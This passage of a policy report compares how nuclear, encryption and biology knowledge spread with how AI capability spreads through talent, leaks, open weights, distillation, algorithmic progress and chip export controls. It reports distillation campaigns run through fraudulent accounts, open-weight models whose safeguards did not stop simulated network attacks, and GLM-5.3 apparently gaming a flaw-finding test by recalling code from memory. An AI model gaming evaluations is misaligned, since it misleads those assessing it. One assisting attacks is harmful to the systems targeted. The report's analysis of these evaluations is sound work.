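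Khan was a visitor who went home, and Carrigan finds that nuclear skills usually spread this way. Successful programmes have almost always relied on their own citizens and sent some of them abroad to learn. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their services abroad, so it paid for projects to re-employ them. The projects made slow progress, but the scientists never left en masse for hostile states. Meanwhile, by 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Parliament had made a similar mistake when it threatened emigrants, since Francis Lowell of Boston got the design of the power loom by touring British mills as a visitor.

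Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. The low number is strong evidence that a capability need not spread as far as the knowledge behind it, but much weaker evidence that controls on material are the reason. For decades, Japan and Germany have had the money, engineers and nuclear industries to build a bomb, and both have chosen not to. The United States protects them, and many of their citizens oppose nuclear weapons. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end programmes they had started. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

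Counting only the countries that have nuclear weapons also misses how close some other countries are to building them. A country that enriches uranium for power stations, for example, has already done part of the work towards a bomb. Kennedy's fear is also a poor baseline, because he voiced it to win support for preventing what he feared.

### Encryption

Encryption turns a message into something that only the intended reader can understand. Until the 1970s, the sender and the reader both needed the same secret key and a safe way to share it. *Public-key cryptography* removes this problem by using two keys, one to lock messages and one to unlock them. The reader can publish the first without revealing the second.

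One method, called RSA, works in this way with small numbers:

1. The owner multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, to get 33. She publishes 33 and another number, 3. She keeps a third number, 7, to herself.
2. Somebody who wants to send her the message 4 raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64. Dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, and he sends that.
3. She raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which is the original message.

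An eavesdropper who split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the private number. Splitting 33 is easy, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split their product with an ordinary computer. The whole method is short enough to write on a postcard, and anyone with a computer can use it.

GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography first and told almost nobody. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the following year. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's method.

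GCHQ did not acknowledge its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, so by one measure it kept the secret for 27 years. But it had the idea to itself for only about six years, and RSA for about four. After that, students could read about them in a journal. The model of several groups searching independently would predict this, and GCHQ could not know how many others were looking.

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, tried to slow public research on cryptography. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing such research might break the laws on exporting weapons. Researchers kept publishing. In the early 1980s some of them agreed to send papers to the NSA for comment before publication, but this was voluntary and gradually lapsed. Physicists had cooperated with Breit in 1940, when they feared a German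 bomb, but few cryptographers had a comparable fear of private email.

The government had more control over products. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the 1990s, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Somebody who can try a million keys a second will find a 40-bit key in about six days on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key would take 2<sup>88</sup> times as long, far longer than the age of the universe. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the foreign version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

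Meanwhile, strong encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people soon copied it around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book because the export rules treated books more leniently than disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

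Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him that the rules required a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of appeal judges agreed in May 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. As with *The Progressive*, the government changed its position before a final ruling. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most encryption products after a review, and let people publish source code if they notified officials.

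Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software while industry pressed for change. The controls clearly failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, since researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. But they probably did keep most foreigners from using strong encryption by default for several years, because most people use whatever their browser came with, and that delay would have been valuable to a spy agency that reads ordinary traffic.

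The controls also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys of the 1990s, because the software's makers had never removed the option, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

Foreign customers also had a reason to find suppliers that Washington could not restrict. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same reaction to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own systems, even though most European governments were American allies.

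### The influenza papers

In the earlier cases, officials mostly tried to stop a rival government or a foreign customer, but in 2011 officials worried about any laboratory that might repeat an experiment. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic, and they submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

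In December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended, but could not require, that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. By then Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the papers. People also learned from the public argument that such a virus was possible, so the board could only hope to protect the data.

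Health officials in countries with bird flu had a good reason to see the redacted details, which might help them recognise dangerous changes in local viruses. But there was no system for deciding who could see the full papers and keeping the details from spreading further, and American law made it hard to set one up quickly. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing in full after a delay.

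The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its advice, supporting publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The new versions explained the risks and benefits more clearly, and made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

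The suppression therefore lasted about six months, but the interruptions to the research lasted longer. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The American government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two other viruses from October 2014 until December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. The government could withhold money more easily than a finished paper, because it supplied much of the money, whereas several journals, two research teams and dozens of readers already had the results.

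Nobody is known to have caused an outbreak with the published methods. That is somewhat reassuring, but few people would have both the skill and the wish to do it, so a dozen years without a known case do not show that publication was safe or that the work was worth the risk.

### Why encryption spread and nuclear weapons did not

The first owners of the atomic bomb and of RSA both lost their monopolies after about four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own and the MIT team found what Cocks had found. Today nine states have the bomb, while billions of people use encryption, for example in banking apps. Both ideas are in textbooks. The obvious difference is that a bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can look for, while encryption needs only an ordinary computer.

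Al-Qaeda wanted both nuclear weapons and encryption. It tried to buy uranium in the 1990s but never obtained a nuclear weapon, while its supporters released their own encryption program in 2007. No treaty or alliance restrained the organisation in either case, so the outcomes must have differed mostly because of what each technology required. To build a bomb, al-Qaeda would also have needed engineers and somewhere safe for them to work, but the lack of material was enough to stop it.

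Scarcity explains much less about countries like Japan, which owns tonnes of plutonium from its power stations. They must have held back mostly because of alliances, treaties and domestic opinion. Scarcity still helped indirectly, because diplomats had to persuade only a few dozen governments, which they could check on afterwards, rather than everybody with a laptop.

Encryption and atomic bombs also differ in who wanted them. Banks, shops and software companies needed encryption and spent years lobbying against the controls, whereas atomic bombs have no legitimate commercial market. Judges and voters were also more willing to defend encryption because it protects its users without physically harming anyone. If it had been as dangerous as a bomb, governments would surely have tried harder to control it. France did go further than the United States for a time, and until 1999 people there generally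 needed official approval to use strong encryption. This must have reduced lawful use, but it would have done little to stop a determined person who could hide the program on a disk.

Britain's experience suggests that being easy to spot does not make a technology easy to contain. A spinning machine was large, heavy and easy for a customs officer to recognise. But craftsmen could build another from wood, iron and brass, which every industrial rival had, so once one person who knew the design, such as Samuel Slater, had crossed the Atlantic, there was no further shipment to stop. By contrast, a state that wants a nuclear bomb needs fissile material as well as the design, and it needs more for every bomb it builds.

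## How does AI capability spread from one developer to others?

People can copy a finished AI model as easily as an encryption program, but training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A developer that is behind can read a rival's papers, hire its staff, obtain its secrets, download its weights, train on its model's answers or work out the method independently. The benefits vary by route. A developer can use downloaded weights immediately but learns little from them about how to build a better model. Hiring an experienced researcher doesn't give it a model, but the researcher may know how to build several.

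### Papers, code and people

Papers and published code give everyone the same explicit knowledge on the same day. Whether readers can build on it depends partly on how much computing capacity they need to test an idea. Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3, a model from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of these innovations came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s. Leading developers buy these Nvidia chips by the tens of thousands, but a university group could manage with eight.

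Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas which do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Developers who read about ideas in published research have to find out which are worth scaling up, and each large test is expensive. People who have worked at a leading company already know some of the ideas that work at scale. They also know what failed, which companies rarely publish.

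AI researchers change employers often. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by the end of 2023, and some of them founded companies, including Cohere in Toronto and Sakana AI in Tokyo. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so researchers can quickly take what they know to a rival company.

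Scher thinks that probably thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. That is a small number for a world industry, but it is hundreds of times the number of American nuclear weapons designers, and many of these people already live in different countries. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. China no longer depends on returning emigrants, and its government has begun to worry about losing people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

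### Leaks and rediscovery

Secrets can also leak while the people who know them still work at the company. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese firms. Those who receive stolen files may still have to repeat much of the work, as the Soviet team did after getting Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb. Nobody knows how often such leaks occur, because the successful ones seldom reach a court.

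Some people in the industry doubted that its secrets were worth much. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the argument in an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, that AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model. It said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, but kept the details and most of the model's reasoning hidden. Ten weeks later DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. In January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, R1, and described the method. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

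One would expect this if several groups were searching and one announced that the search could succeed. OpenAI kept its method secret but still had a lead of only a few months. DeepSeek had probably started before the announcement, though, so the gap doesn't measure how long it takes to rediscover the method from scratch. OpenAI also later suspected that DeepSeek had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models.

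### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others get the model's capabilities all at once. They can run it privately, adapt it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Rivals can also build on the weights and skip much of the most expensive training.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Few people could run a model this large on their own machines, but companies with data centres can run it and sell access.

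Chinese developers now publish most of the best open-weight models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter lets customers switch between many companies' models, so its users are probably more willing than most to try a cheap new one.

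AI capability spreads through published weights only while developers choose to publish them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of a successor, Muse Spark. RedMonk finds that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that their reasons have become more commercial.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation requires only a model's answers. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. A company that sells its model's answers is therefore also selling material that competitors could use to train their own models.

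DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains one of the clearest public tests of whether training on one model's outputs can transfer its capability to another. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, to train smaller models from other developers. One of these models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1. It scored 72.6% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, and it scored 47%.

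A student model that scores well on mathematics may still lack other abilities its teacher has. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (a Reuters investigation) says that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It mainly helps with *post-training*, in which a developer refines how a model handles particular tasks. The model gets its basic abilities from *pretraining*, an earlier and much larger stage that uses enormous amounts of text. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models sooner, and limits on computing power to do more to delay the next generation.

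### The dispute over distillation

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also said that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems.

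In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made a more detailed allegation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This would have broken Anthropic's terms of service and its regional restrictions. Anthropic accepted that distillation itself is legitimate and that leading laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

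The alleged campaigns were far too small to replace pretraining. At an average of 1,000 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that models process) per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion to pretrain V3, roughly 900 times as many. But the campaigns were easily large enough to improve a model's reasoning or coding, since 16 million exchanges is twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment.

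A White House official said in July that Moonshot had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture. In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

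Most of this evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't check, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Even an accurate count of exchanges wouldn't show how much a student model had learned from them, or how good it would have been without them.

Efforts to block distillation provide some later evidence. People familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters in November that its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One of them blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If that is right, Zhipu had been relying on other companies' models to some extent. But the source was anonymous, and new American limits on renting chips abroad threatened to delay the same model further. Zhipu also released a smaller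 model, GLM-5.4, that month.

The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether anyone has done wrong. In July, American commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators and warned that some of it could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no commitments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wrote later that month that sanctions were possible. After several American agencies issued a joint warning in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

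Distillation is not illegal in itself. American developers have mostly complained that the accused companies broke their terms of service, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. Developers can close accounts, block suspicious use and hide more of a model's reasoning, but they still have to give paying customers useful answers.

Other American companies worried that the government would go too far. After the July accusations, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of the week. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so the day after it appeared.

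### How quickly the need for compute falls

A developer can also catch up through *algorithmic progress*, in which better algorithms and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a leading developer uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model, and a smaller one has enough compute for only 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundredth as much. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the same capability will take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after four years, and the smaller developer will be able to reach it soon after.

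In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the requirement after *t* years is the original amount divided by *g<sup>t</sup>*. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute catches up when *g<sup>t</sup>* = 100, so that

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*)

Estimates of *g* differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 in January 2025. That December, Scher argued that the rate for developers who are catching up might be as high as 60.

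| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years to catch up with one hundredth of the compute | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | Close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| 4 | 3.3 | Amodei's guess |
| 6 | 2.6 | Shown for comparison |
| 16 | 1.7 | Shown for comparison |
| 60 | 1.1 | Scher's high figure |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Ho's team looked at how well models predict text. Scher used later models' test scores, which also reflect better data, better post-training and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that does this benefits from the compute somebody else used to build the stronger model, so its own progress appears to need remarkably little.

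In data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the answer depends heavily on which models one compares. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek used less than a sixth of the compute about 21 months later, which gives a *g* of about 2.8 even without counting V3's higher score.

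However, Epoch also lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 147 points and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 using about 1/86 as much compute. Comparing these two models would put *g* in the thousands, which is too high to be the general rate. Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than other developers did.

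The formula also gives only the time needed to reach a fixed target. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability, but also lets the leader build something better with the compute it already has. The leader will usually still be first to discover a dangerous new capability, and others will reach it later. By the time a smaller developer matches the leader's model after 4.2 years, the leader may have stopped using it.

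The interval is shorter if both developers keep expanding. If each increases its compute fivefold a year and *g* is 2.8, its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is then ln(100)/ln(14), or about 1.7 years, behind. The best open-weight developers are much closer than that, so they must have more than a hundredth of the leaders' effective compute, or other help.

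### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the closed frontier from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch's test favors open-weight models, because it counts a model as having caught up if its score might plausibly equal the older leader's. If the test required a higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. On any given day the leader was ahead by an average of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to close.

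Epoch gives two further reasons to think its figure is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside services that run open-weight models for these tests may run them badly.

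The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI tested the long attacks on fewer simulated networks and considers that comparison weaker.

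Newer estimates of the lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, finds that GLM-5.3, from August 2026, matched the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated in November that the general lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine if measures against distillation keep working. But Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and an American model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

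These estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. Raschka measured how long ago the leaders reached the score that an open-weight model has now. That number can stay small just after the leaders jump ahead, because the open-weight model is still close to where they were recently. Tom's Hardware guessed how long the next step would take. In the same month, the leading Claude model scored 65 on a widely used index of general ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

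Buyers may also care less about a lag in test scores than about whether a model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Kimi K3's cyber skills

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. They gave it access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome on that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary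 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives most of the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds GLM-5.2's result for code execution.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |
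| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed one full attack, and an attacker may need only one. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The agencies called these results preliminary. They had to limit the number of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. The agencies also turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table suggests.

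The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers can't learn much from refusals, and American companies restrict cyber requests. But another Chinese model soon did much better. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Mythos Preview, which AISI had described as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, came out in April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, matched it on this test about four months later.

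Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, so it may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than its score implies. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily change how far GLM-5.3 is behind them.

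### Do diminishing returns favour those who follow?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage of leading developers will eventually shrink however much they spend. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small, fixed budget.

Their argument starts from the way a model's *loss* falls as its developer uses more compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They use the formula

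*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because some of human writing is unpredictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, and the next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Each improvement is smaller than the last and costs ten times as much.

Two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Both benefit from algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year and from chips that give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. The meek developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results.

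| Years from the start | Leader's spending | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its spending keeps growing enormously. This happens because both models are approaching the same floor, and the leader's model has less room left to improve.

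People who only want to run a model may benefit sooner than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. They found that the gap between models that are cheap to run and the best models had narrowed quickly on a general knowledge test. When they compared models by training budget instead, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

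The argument depends on loss being a good guide to what people care about. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny improvement in predicting text can reflect a large new ability, such as learning arithmetic. Their formula also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human writing. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise and learn things that nobody has written down, so there may be no nearby limit on how much it can improve. In a contest, a small advantage can decide who wins. Gundlach and colleagues accept that the leaders might keep pulling away in such cases.

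The cheap models of 2026 support the argument best on tasks that somebody had already mastered. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost an average of $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran DeepSeek's model through another provider, so the real cost may have been different. The argument is weaker for writing exploits, which is a contest against the people who wrote the software. In July the best American models got arbitrary code execution on about half of ExploitBench's flaws, while Kimi K3 got none. GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later suggest that such a gap can close quickly, but by then its developer was catching up with a model from April.

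None of the Chinese developers is "meek" in the paper's sense. Epoch's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 corresponds to about $58 million at the price Gundlach and colleagues use, tens of thousands of times the meek budget of $1,000. The short lag of open-weight models therefore shows that wealthy companies can stay close to even wealthier ones, but it is weak evidence of what someone could train on the meek budget.

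In the model, the meek developer also gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader has it. That was more realistic when leading companies published most of their methods. Even when improvements are public, some may not help small developers much. Scher cites later work by Gundlach and others, which found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on how much compute a developer uses. If those improvements mainly help the largest training runs, developers with small budgets will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

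## Do controls on chips and computing power slow the spread of AI?

A government can't take back a published training method, but it may be able to stop a developer from buying the chips to use it. The United States has tried to do this to Chinese developers since October 2022. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones, which could mean that the controls have failed, or that the gap would be smaller without them.

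### Where the supply is narrow

A few companies dominate each stage of making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading ones. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

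Several of these companies are foreign, but they rely on American software, machines or components. The American government therefore claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need American permission to supply a Chinese customer. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

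Large training runs are hard to hide. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. The chips are easier to hide. They are hard to make, like fissile material, but Nvidia sells millions of them a year to ordinary businesses, and no inspectors track each one.

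### From speed limits to country quotas

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first ones on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design weapons and monitor its citizens. Those controls also covered civilian buyers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, explains that China's policy is to make its best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so CSIS concludes that controls can't effectively target the military alone.

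The 2022 US rule restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's calculating speed, slowed its connections to other chips, and legally sold this version in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. US officials had also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

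In October 2023 the bureau replaced its link-speed test with one based on *Total Processing Performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips now needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was lower but they packed a lot of performance into a small area. The rule also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop China from buying through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them.

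In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the December package was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. These aims are easier to test than the military aims of the 2022 controls.

The following month, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups.

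| Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres |
| China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo | Practically none |

The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the US controls to the rationing system that the Allied powers used in the First World War. The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. American cloud companies could build abroad with a single authorisation, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside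 that group, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

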